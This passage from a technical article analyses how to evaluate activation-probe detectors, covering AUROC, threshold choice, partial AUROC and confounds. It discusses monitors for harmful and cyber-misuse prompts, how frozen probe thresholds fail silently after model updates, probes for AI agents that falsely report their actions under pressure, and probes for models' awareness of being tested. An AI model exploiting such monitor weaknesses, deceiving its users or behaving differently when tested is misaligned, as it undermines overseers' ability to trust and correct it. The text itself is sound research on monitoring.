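| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The detector is useless in both columns. Much of the rise in accuracy comes from the option of setting a threshold that flags nothing, which gives an accuracy of 0.80 here. The same detector's AUROC averages 0.5 because the researcher has no threshold to choose, although picking the best layer or latent on the test set would inflate it, as described earlier.

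More data reduces the problem. With 36 inputs of each class, a useless detector's best balanced accuracy averages 0.57, and with 500 of each it averages 0.52. The problem persists in large test sets when positives are rare, because a few positives that rank near the top by chance can raise F1 substantially.

### Detectors with no natural threshold

AUROC suits detectors whose scores have no obvious cut-off. The clearest case is difference-in-means, which produces a direction but no threshold, and a score of zero has no special meaning. In the two-entry example from earlier, w was (2, 2). If the mean activation is (5, 5) for negatives and (7, 7) for positives, their average scores are 20 and 28. With a standard deviation of 4.5 in each class, the AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold of zero would flag practically everything and give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

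The midpoint between the class averages, 24, would be a reasonable threshold, with a balanced accuracy of 0.81, but choosing it assumes that the two classes have equal spreads and weights them equally. Comparing difference-in-means with a logistic probe by accuracy therefore also compares two ways of setting a threshold, whereas AUROC compares only the rankings.

A threshold of 0.5 can be a very poor choice for a rare concept, even though it seems natural for logistic probes because it is the midpoint of the probabilities they output. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained an image classifier to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 images. At a threshold of 0.5, it never predicted 11 of the 14 findings, and its average F1 was 0.031, but its average AUROC was 0.729. It never flagged edema or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), although their AUROCs were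 0.849 and 0.830.

Edema has a prevalence of 1.8%, so flagging nothing gives an accuracy of 98.2%, which would have hidden the classifier's failure to flag any cases. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy show a similar effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, for which lower is better. The classifier's average of 0.045 is low, but only slightly better than the 0.047 obtained by always predicting each finding's prevalence.

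They attribute the failure to the threshold and the calibration of the scores, and suggest choosing a separate threshold for each finding on validation data. The threshold is probably the larger cause. If the scores for images with and without edema followed bell curves of equal width, and the classifier converted them into perfectly calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would still catch only about 2% of the cases. Because edema is so rare, an image must show very strong evidence of it before edema becomes more likely than not.

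But a better threshold wouldn't make this a good detector. On the same bell curves, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy would catch 77% of edema cases, but only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

### What happens when every score moves

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, but it can make a fixed threshold perform much worse. In the ten-input example, a threshold of 0.55 gives a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 1/6. Adding 0.2 to every score raises the false-positive rate to 1/2. Subtracting 0.3 from the original scores lowers recall to 0.25.

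Updating a language model can cause such shifts, because a probe trained on the old version's activations is then applied to the new version's. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with a publicly released successor and ran the same prompts again, keeping the probes and thresholds fixed. They tested 18 combinations of model update and dataset.

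In 10 of the 18 cells, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In one it fell by more than half, and in the other seven it stayed within a factor of two. No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. The most extreme cells in each direction were both updates of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model:

| Update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 0.396 to 0.791 | 0.917 to 0.911 |
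| Instruction-tuned v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 94% | 0.738 to 0.365 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

After the first update, the monitor would flag nearly one benign prompt in seven. After the second, it would miss almost two thirds of harmful prompts but raise hardly any false alarms, so its operators might not notice the problem. AUROC fell slightly in both cases, which doesn't show which failure occurred. A check for an AUROC drop of 0.05 or a value below 0.70 found no problem in any of the 18 cells.

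The first update looks much like adding a constant to every score. If both classes' scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% and recall from 0.36 to 0.82. In general, though, the spread of the scores also changes. Across 63 combinations of update and layer from the second half of the study, a model that used only the change in the benign scores' mean matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases. Including the change in their standard deviation raised this to 90.5%.

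The counts deserve some caution. Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after seeing their first scores, and for four of the ten cells that doubled, the uncertainty interval includes values below two. Eight of the ten doublings were among the nine cells that mostly covered updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, and two were among the other nine, which mostly covered later updates. The two groups also differ in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. With a target false-positive rate of 5% instead of 1%, the rate doubled in only five cells.

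The fix is simple because the ranking still holds. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine cells where they tried this, the false-positive rate, averaged over repeated splits of the data, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset needs no new labels, but it controls only false positives. In the Mistral case with the 15% false-positive rate, recall after the reset was 0.351, a little lower than the original 0.396.

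Operators can also use the stored benign prompts to detect changes in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate after an update from the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this estimate flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for the check based on AUROC. It correctly left 90% of the other cases unflagged.

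### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Even when nothing has shifted, recall can be poor at a threshold set for few false alarms. Recent deception probes vary widely in their recall at such thresholds.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, put AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and used a language model to judge whether the agents' reports matched what they had done. The researchers then fed the transcripts to a second, open-weight model and trained linear probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, with 37 positive and 295 negative runs. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

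| False-positive rate per neutral turn | Positive runs caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a recall of about 71% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison with the table is only rough, because Zhang and colleagues count recall per run but set the thresholds so that a given share of single turns triggers a false alarm. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a rate of 1% per turn could mean false alarms in as many as 16% of runs.

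AUROC can narrow this down if it uses the same whole-run scores as recall. As shown earlier, 1 − AUROC is the average false-positive rate at the positives' scores, which is 2.1% here. The strictest threshold misses 30 of the 37 positives. Because those 30 score below the threshold, the false-positive rate at each of their scores is at least as high as at the threshold. The strictest threshold therefore flags at most 0.021 × 37/30, or 2.6%, of negative runs. By the same reasoning, the middle threshold flags at most 4.9%. The false alarms must be concentrated in a few runs.

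Even so, a recall of 18.9% is far lower than most readers would expect from an AUROC of 0.979. With only 37 positives, the 95% interval for that recall is about 9% to 34%.

Other deception probes have done much better. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Shire and Kim report that the AUROC was above 0.998 against control responses, and that a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on those responses missed 4% of the deceptive responses on one dataset. That miss rate is almost exactly what two bell curves of equal width would give for an AUROC of 0.998. The different outcomes in the two studies are a good reason to measure recall at a strict threshold directly rather than infer it from AUROC.

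### Setting thresholds on validation data

Two teams that built probes for real products set their thresholds on validation data and then held them fixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary benign prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of 1 percentage point in the rate of missed attacks.

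This approach makes the weight given to each error explicit, unlike accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1. The weights are still a judgment, so a team with different priorities would choose a different threshold.

Kramár and colleagues also drew the validation and test prompts from different distributions, so that the thresholds couldn't benefit from similarity between the two sets. For example, the ordinary benign prompts were all about coding in the test set, but none were in the validation set. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the short benign prompts in the test set. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

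Some thresholds failed badly when prompts became much longer. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed among long stretches of code, presumably because the many harmless tokens lowered the average. A probe that took maximum scores over tokens missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones, because a maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances to be high.

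Error rates at one threshold can't show whether these probes ranked the long prompts badly or just needed another threshold. An AUROC computed on the long prompts alone would distinguish the two. If it were high, a threshold that depended on length might be enough, but if it were close to 0.5, no threshold would help.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a similar monitor from the company Reflection AI. They set thresholds so that at most 1% or at most 5% of benign validation conversations would raise an alarm. They count whole conversations because a single false alarm can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged very different shares of three benign test sets:

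| Benign test set | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Held-out conversations like those in the validation set | 5.44% |
| Coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Single questions about security | 5.73% |

The threshold transferred almost perfectly to conversations from the same sources. On ordinary coding sessions it raised about a tenth as many false alarms, which is better for users but makes the validation rate a poor estimate for those sessions. Both results support measuring the false-positive rate again on the type of traffic where the monitor will be used.

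Comparing detectors at fixed thresholds can also be misleading. Alfano and colleagues tested the probe and three language models prompted as classifiers on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 benign ones. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests, and the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 52.7%. But the probe also flagged 2.00% of the benign requests, compared with 0.13% for DeepSeek, so the probe's higher recall may just reflect a looser threshold.

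### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC allows a comparison at low false-positive rates without committing to a single threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve from a false-positive rate of 0 up to a chosen limit x. Because the raw area can't exceed x, researchers usually rescale it so that chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. If a is the raw area, the rescaled value is

½ × [1 + (a − x²/2) / (x − x²/2)].

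Here x²/2 is the area under the chance diagonal, and x is the area under a perfect detector's curve. In the ten-input example, recall is 0.5 at every false-positive rate between 0 and 1/6. With a limit of 10%, the raw area is 0.05 and the rescaled value is 0.74, lower than the full AUROC of 0.81.

Alfano and colleagues used the 10% limit, and it changed the order of the detectors on the harmful and benign requests described above:

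| Detector | AUROC | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.962 | 0.867 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 |

The probe has the highest full AUROC but the lowest partial AUROC of the four, so its ROC curve must cross those of the language models. Dividing the raw area by the limit gives the average recall over that range, which is about 75% for the probe and 80% for DeepSeek. The standard errors of the partial areas are 0.009 to 0.012, so there is some evidence that the probe does worse than DeepSeek over this range, but the gap between the probe and Kimi could easily be noise.

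Partial AUROC depends on the chosen limit on the false-positive rate, and researchers who try several limits on the test data can pick the one that favours their detector. A limit of 10% may also be too loose for a monitor. False-positive rates up to 1% make up only a tenth of that range, so a detector can do well over the whole range and still perform badly where the monitor would operate. A limit of 1% would be more relevant but noisier, because with 750 benign requests the result would depend on the seven or eight that score highest.

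### Does AUROC put inconsistent prices on errors?

Partial AUROC discards the thresholds that nobody would use. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) raised a more basic objection to how AUROC weights thresholds. He called AUROC "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of the cost of errors, because it implies different costs for different classifiers.

His argument starts from the fact that the best threshold depends on the relative severity of the two errors. If inputs with a certain score have a two-thirds chance of being positive, flagging them is no better or worse than not flagging them when a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed positive. Each threshold is therefore the best choice for one severity ratio, at least when the chance of being positive rises steadily with the score.

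Hand then showed that AUROC is equivalent to a weighted average of the smallest achievable loss over many cost ratios. The weight of each ratio depends on how many of the detector's scores lie near the corresponding threshold, so detectors with different score distributions get different weights.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the scores in each class follow a bell curve. If the class means are 1 standard deviation apart, the cost ratios at which neither error is more than twice as costly as the other get 46% of the total weight. If the means are 3 standard deviations apart, these ratios get 6%, because few inputs have scores in the ambiguous middle. Yet the cost of a missed attack surely doesn't depend on which probe a company uses.

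As an alternative to AUROC, Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every detector. By default, it gives the most weight to equal costs and little to extreme cost ratios. H is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The two measures can disagree. On a small dataset of bank customers, the classifier with the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) had the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). But both classifiers were barely better than chance and Hand gives no error bars, so the example is weak evidence of how often the choice of measure matters.

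In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. They call this assumption "overly optimistic" because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. They also point out that nobody disputes the interpretation of AUROC as the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, and that this interpretation involves no costs.

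Their alternative is to set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen input and to draw the relative cost independently from a uniform distribution. The procedure is then the same for every detector, and AUROC turns out to be a rescaled average of balanced accuracy. On a large test set,

average balanced accuracy = 1/4 + AUROC/2.

A useless detector averages 0.5, and a perfect one averages only 0.75 because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad. In the ten-input example, averaging over the 11 possible threshold positions gives 0.642, close to the 0.656 from the formula.

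The reply shows that one can read AUROC as an average performance without weighting errors differently for different detectors. But this reading assumes that someone picks thresholds at random and ignores how serious the errors are, and no one should run a monitor that way. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) later repeated the objection, still in terms of the relative severity of errors.

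The dispute matters less for concept detectors than it may seem. Hand's objection doesn't apply when a researcher asks whether activations separate two classes, because that is a question about ranking. A team that knows roughly how serious each type of error is can weight the errors directly, as Kramár and colleagues did, and needs neither AUROC nor the default version of H. The objection is strongest against the common practice of comparing detectors by AUROC and recommending the winner for deployment.

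### Matching the measure to the claim

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) turned the point about thresholds into general advice. Users should start from what they know about the conditions of use, choose thresholds in a way that fits this knowledge, and compare the losses they would then expect. For concept detectors, this leads to roughly the following choices:

| Claim | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
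|---|---|---|
| The scores separate positives from negatives | AUROC | A confidence interval and a text-only baseline |
| One detector ranks better than another when false alarms must be rare | Partial AUROC, or recall at one strict false-positive rate | The limit or rate, and the number of negatives |
| A monitor will catch a certain share of cases | Recall at a threshold fixed on validation data | The false-positive rate on test data, counted in the same unit as recall |
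| Most alarms will be correct | Precision | The prevalence it assumes |
| A detector still works after a model update | Recall and false-positive rate at the old threshold | AUROC, to show whether a new threshold would be enough |
| One monitor makes less costly errors than another | Weighted error rate | The weights and the reasons for them |
| A yes-or-no detector is better than guessing | Balanced accuracy | Recall and false-positive rate separately |
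| One yes-or-no detector finds positives with fewer errors than another on the same test set | F1 | The prevalence and how the researcher chose the threshold |
| Most decisions are correct | Accuracy | The accuracy of never flagging anything |

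## What does a high AUROC show about the model?

By itself, a high AUROC shows only that a detector's scores separate two particular sets of inputs. Researchers often conclude much more from it, up to the claim that the model uses the concept. The table lists the usual claims from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What else could produce the AUROC | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The scores separate these two sets of inputs | Chance, or choosing the detector on the test data | A confidence interval and untouched test data |
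| The detector tracks the concept | Topic, length, format or data source | Matched pairs, hard negatives and the AUROC of the correlate alone |
| The detector works on new data | Habits of one dataset | Tests on sources absent from training |
| The model represents the concept | A probe that learned the task from simpler features | Control tasks and a text-only baseline |
| The model uses the concept | Information that is present but has no effect | Interventions on the activations |

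### When separation is enough

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether a model's activations separate two classes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested whether the activations of language models compressed to 4 bits per weight still separate true answers from hallucinated ones, meaning fluent answers with no factual basis. Across three models and four datasets, the best layer's linear probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 on held-out answers, which shows that the activations still separate the two.

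AUROC is sufficient for a claim like this because it directly measures how well the probe separates the classes. The claim would still be true if the probe relied entirely on answer length. The operator of a monitor may not care what the probe relies on either, as long as the same cue also correlates with the label in real traffic.

A low AUROC can also be evidence against stronger claims. If a supposed deception detector can't rank deceptive answers above honest ones on the same topic, it doesn't detect deception, even if it scored well on an easier test.

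### Length

A correlate is a property other than the concept that differs between positives and negatives. Length is a common one in hallucination data, including HaluEval-QA, where all of Aiersilan's linear probes scored at least 0.997. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the hallucinated answers in this dataset, which ChatGPT wrote on request, average 66 characters, while the correct ones average 14. About 90% of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more gives a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, for an AUROC of 0.925.

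Length can also predict errors that a model was not instructed to make. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays and found that response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and about 0.9 within some individual models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers to ordinary questions also tend to be longer. A monitor can reasonably use length as a cue, but a probe that relies on length provides no evidence about whether the model represents truth.

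One way to check whether a detector relies on input length is to compute AUROC separately for inputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for the Latent Critic detector, which scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands. Length therefore can't explain most of its success, although it could still affect the score within the top band, which is wide (174 to 854 characters).

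### Format and data source

Matching for length doesn't remove other correlates. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to tell whether a prompt is a test or a real request. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova matched the two sets for length, trained a probe on them, and then tried it on two further sets with the formats swapped. A second probe learned from all four sets:

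| Prompts | Called a test by the first probe | Called a test by the second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

By the formula for yes-or-no detectors, the first probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on the two sets it was trained on and 0.03 on the other two, because it detects the format.

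Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept is less certain, because the probe was tested on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on and could have learned to recognize each dataset instead. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, even though both datasets are safety benchmarks.

### Matched pairs and hard negatives

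Matched pairs, in which each negative is a minimally edited positive, control for many correlates because the topic, source and length barely change. Hard negatives control for fewer correlates, but they can reveal a specific confusion. For example, using cats as negatives can show whether the dog detector described earlier mistakes cats for dogs.

Ordinary AUROC can understate a detector's success on matched pairs, because it also compares each positive with the negatives from other pairs. Suppose three positives score 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, and their matched negatives score 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The positive scores higher in every matched pair, but AUROC is only 6/9, or 0.67, and it would fall toward 0.5 with more pairs of this kind. The detector does respond to the concept, but the topic moves its scores much more, so a monitor with one threshold would work poorly. The share of matched pairs that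 the detector ranks correctly is therefore worth reporting alongside the AUROC.

### Why the hallucination probes beat their rivals

Aiersilan compared the probes with detectors that sample the model's answers to the same question several times and measure how much they vary. None of these detectors scored above 0.541. Aiersilan correctly attributes the gap between them and the probes to the evaluation protocol.

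The benchmark supplies one true and one false answer to each question. The probe uses the activations at the end of a supplied answer, but a sampling detector receives only the question, so it gives both answers the same score apart from random variation. If question A scores higher than question B, the detector correctly ranks A's true answer above B's false one but wrongly ranks A's false answer above B's true one. These two results cancel, so AUROC is 0.5 even if the detector is excellent at predicting the model's own mistakes.

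The comparison therefore says nothing about which method would work better in use, where the model writes its own answer.

The probes' own scores also call for caution. One of the four datasets consists of 400 statements generated from 78 facts. Its 200 true statements must repeat those facts, so many test statements probably have copies in the training data, which makes the AUROC of 1.000 on that dataset weak evidence. On HaluEval-QA, a single number had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. It measures the spread of the last token's attention over the earlier text in the first of the model's 28 or 32 processing blocks. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates when the background text supports the answer. But the first block has barely begun to process the text, so a surface difference such as length or final punctuation seems at least as likely an explanation.

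A length-matched version of HaluEval-QA would help settle this. Testing each probe on the other datasets, which Aiersilan calls an important next step, would also help.

### How much can a detector score without the evidence?

To judge whether a correlate matters, researchers can calculate the highest AUROC it could produce. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* for verifiers, which are text classifiers that check an AI-written statement about a patient's X-ray against the radiologist's report and a cited reference text. An example is positive only if the report agrees with the statement and the cited text supports it.

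A verifier that isn't given the report must assign the same score to all examples with the same statement and citation. Its highest possible AUROC comes from scoring each such group by its share of positives.

A rough calculation shows how high this can go. One test set had 1,109 positives, 845 negatives that the report contradicted, and 2,402 negatives with an unsupporting citation. Suppose a verifier recognizes every bad citation but can only guess about the report. Its AUROC is

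(2,402 + 845/2) / (2,402 + 845) = 0.87.

One language model that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fine-tuned without contradicted examples behaved almost exactly like this. Its AUROC was 0.865, but when they showed it the same statement and citation with an agreeing report and with a contradicting one, it scored the agreeing version higher only 50.2% of the time.

The true ceiling is higher than 0.87 because some combinations of statement and citation are positive more often than others. On the training sets, the ceiling was 0.963 to 0.995 with contradicted examples and 1.000 without them. A simple word-frequency classifier that never saw the report reached an AUROC of 0.966 on the test set, higher than any of the 12 public verifiers and untuned language models in the study.

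Verifiers trained with contradicted examples and varied citations had AUROCs of 0.984 to 0.992, not far above the word-frequency classifier. However, they ranked 90% to 93% of the matched pairs correctly, while that classifier can get only 50% right. At thresholds that accepted 90% of supported test examples, they accepted an average of 24% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 83% for verifiers trained without contradicted examples.

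The same calculation would work for activation probes. A researcher can group inputs by a correlate such as source or length, score each group by its share of positives, and compute the AUROC, which is the ceiling for a probe that uses only that correlate. The shares should come from the training data, because groups with only one test input would otherwise push the ceiling to 1. A probe that scores above the ceiling must also be using something else, but a lower score doesn't show whether the probe uses the correlate.

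### New data

A detector can use the right information and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained 11 verifiers on examples whose citations drew on only 30 supporting sentences. At their thresholds, the verifiers accepted 90% of the supported examples with familiar sentences. Because they had largely memorized those sentences, they accepted only 0% to 30% when the sentences came from reference articles held out of training.

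Training on 500 supporting sentences raised the range to between 14% and 71%, which is still uneven. The ordinary test set did not reveal the problem because its citations came from the same small pool as the training citations. Fomin's malicious-prompt probes had a milder form of the problem. Each test on a new source is evidence about that source and others like it, so testing on several different sources is more informative than running one large test on a single source.

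### Did the model represent the concept, or did the probe learn it?

Even if a detector passes all these tests, the model may not represent the concept in any interesting sense. A probe is a trained classifier, and it may have learned the task from simpler features in the activations.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict properties of words, such as part of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing which word has which label. Memorization also works on held-out sentences, since most of their words occur in the training sentences.

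Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Linear probes and small neural networks were about equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the neural networks were much better at learning the random labels. The neural networks' high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence about the model.

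For concept detectors, the random labels have to belong to something that appears in both training and test data. Whole passages rarely recur, so random labels on passages would give any probe a held-out AUROC of about 0.5 and be uninformative. In the Taboo experiment, a researcher could randomly reassign the secret words among the 20 fine-tuned copies and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe still scored above 0.999, the original result would be no evidence that the activations represent the words.

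Researchers later disagreed about how simple a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued for using the most accurate probe available, because the aim is to measure information. They also pointed out that activations can't contain more information about a label than the text the model computes them from. On this view, the interesting question is how easy the information is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020) measured this by how few bits it takes to encode the labels given the activations, which penalizes probes that need many examples or a complicated rule.

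A high AUROC from a linear probe is evidence only that the concept is easy to read from the activations. To attribute this to the model's training, a researcher should also show that the probe beats a text-only baseline and, preferably, a probe on the same network with random weights.

### A benchmark whose average fits no concept

Averaging over many concepts can make all these questions harder to see. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), using 37,693 passages. One rule did not run as intended and duplicated the plain mean, leaving 18 distinct rules. Each concept has about 700 positives and 700 negatives for training and up to 300 of each for testing. The published AUROCs come from five-fold cross-validation on the training passages, and the test passages were reserved for secondary checks.

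The best rule splits a passage into four equal segments, averages the activations within each, and averages the four results. Its mean AUROC was 0.7799, against 0.7700 for the plain mean and 0.7640 for the last token. The average of four equal segments' averages is the overall average, so for passages of 300 to 500 tokens, the typical length here, this rule should be almost identical to the plain mean. Its lead over the plain mean probably comes from a difference between the published definition and the code.

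Agarwal also reports that the best rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept of medium difficulty. The detailed results for Llama contradict this, because the last token does better on film-review sentiment (0.934 against 0.898) and on conditional statements (0.693 against 0.492).

The mean itself describes none of the concepts. These are the best rule's results on Llama, where it averages 0.780:

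| Concepts | AUROC | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Academic tone, bureaucratic language, code documentation, depression, narrative, numerical precision | 0.975–1.000 | Passages from a different source |
| Planning | 1.000 | Passages from the same sources, without planning keywords |
| Deference, film-review sentiment, toxicity | 0.886–0.909 | Passages from the same sources with the opposite label |
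| Frustration | 0.877 | Rewritten positives |
| Causation, conditionality, contrast, hedging, legal formality, negation | 0.41–0.49 | Rewritten positives |

No concept has an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.87, and the choice of negatives predicts the score better than the kind of concept does. For academic tone, the positives are research abstracts and the negatives are Reddit posts. Agarwal chose separate sources to stop probes from learning to recognize the source, but this choice lets a probe score well by doing exactly that, as with Fomin's one-sided datasets.

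The lowest scores are also misleading. Agarwal describes five of these six concepts as near chance and concludes that the models' representations are the limiting factor. But with 700 passages in each class, the standard error at chance is only 0.015, so most of these scores are too far below 0.5 to be due to chance.

A likely cause is that cross-validation split up the matched pairs. If a rewritten passage is in the training folds as a negative and its original is in the test fold, the probe gives the original a low score because it has learned that nearly the same text is negative. A small neural network scored lower than the linear probe on the five concepts, by as much as 0.18, which fits this explanation. If there were no signal to find, both would score about 0.5, but if the pairs were split, a probe that memorizes more would do worse. Keeping each pair in one fold and counting the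 pairs that the probe ranks correctly would be a much fairer test of whether the models represent causation or hedging.

### Detection and steering

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does. The most common intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of the detector's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

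Detectors with a high AUROC often steer the model poorly. In AXBENCH, the linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.940 on detection but scored only 0.098 out of 2 on steering. Agarwal used a separate classifier to measure how much steering increased the concept's presence in the text, and most of the averages were within 0.05 of zero. On Llama, the best rule's steering score was negative for three of the seven concepts with near-perfect AUROCs: bureaucratic language (−0.092), planning (−0.015) and code documentation (−0.006).

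The gap may have a simpler explanation than the one Agarwal gives, a fundamental limit in the models' representations. Suppose two entries in the activations both rise when a passage is bureaucratic, but later layers read only the first. A probe on the second entry can have an AUROC of 1 even though adding to that entry doesn't change the output. A direction can therefore correlate with the concept well enough for detection without having the effects that steering needs. The steering results are also noisy because they use ten prompts at each strength.

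The opposite intervention is to remove the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues erased linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much erasing that property hurt word prediction. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on tasks for which a property was useless and found that probes could still recover it, so a property can be highly detectable even when the model doesn't use it.

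### Evaluation awareness in three measurements

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau measured detection, behaviour and steering together. They built a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They applied the direction to six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

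They tested detection on 100 real chatbot requests and 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK, and repeated the test with ten different samples. Every model had a layer with an AUROC above 0.70. They acknowledge that the two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction is unlikely to depend on these because the 16 pairs hold them fixed. This is only partly convincing, because although matched training pairs make a direction less likely to encode length or style, it can still respond to length or style in test prompts that aren't matched.

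To measure behaviour, Heidari and colleagues had the models answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times each. GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each output showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs got a 0. The rank correlation between the direction's scores and these ratings stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model. The researchers conclude that what a model represents internally doesn't necessarily predict what it says.

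The small correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. If a share p of outputs gets a nonzero rating, and all nonzero ratings count alike, then

rank correlation = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5),

where this AUROC measures how well the direction separates outputs with a nonzero rating from the rest. For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3%, so even perfect ranking would give a correlation of only 0.39. Its actual peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.26 if the relationship is reversed. For Nemotron3-49B, p is 0.17%, and perfect ranking would give 0.07. (This treats every output as a separate case; averaging the three ratings for each prompt would change the numbers.)

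The two measurements also differ because the detection AUROC compares MASK prompts with real requests, while the correlation compares MASK prompts, all of which are tests, with one another.

The comparison with random directions is more informative. For four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was lower than the highest from random directions. Heidari and colleagues gave the random directions an advantage by taking the best result over ten sets of them, but a direction that really predicted these remarks should have beaten them more often.

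Steering the activations toward the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and many empty outputs. At full strength, the added vector is about as long as a typical activation, so this is a large change.

These results show that the direction can influence what some models write about being tested, but not that the models rely on it when nobody is steering. To show this, researchers would need prompts on which a model often mentions being tested, and evidence that removing the direction reduces those mentions more than removing random directions does. MASK is unsuitable for this experiment because the models rarely mention being tested on it, which leaves almost no mentions to reduce.
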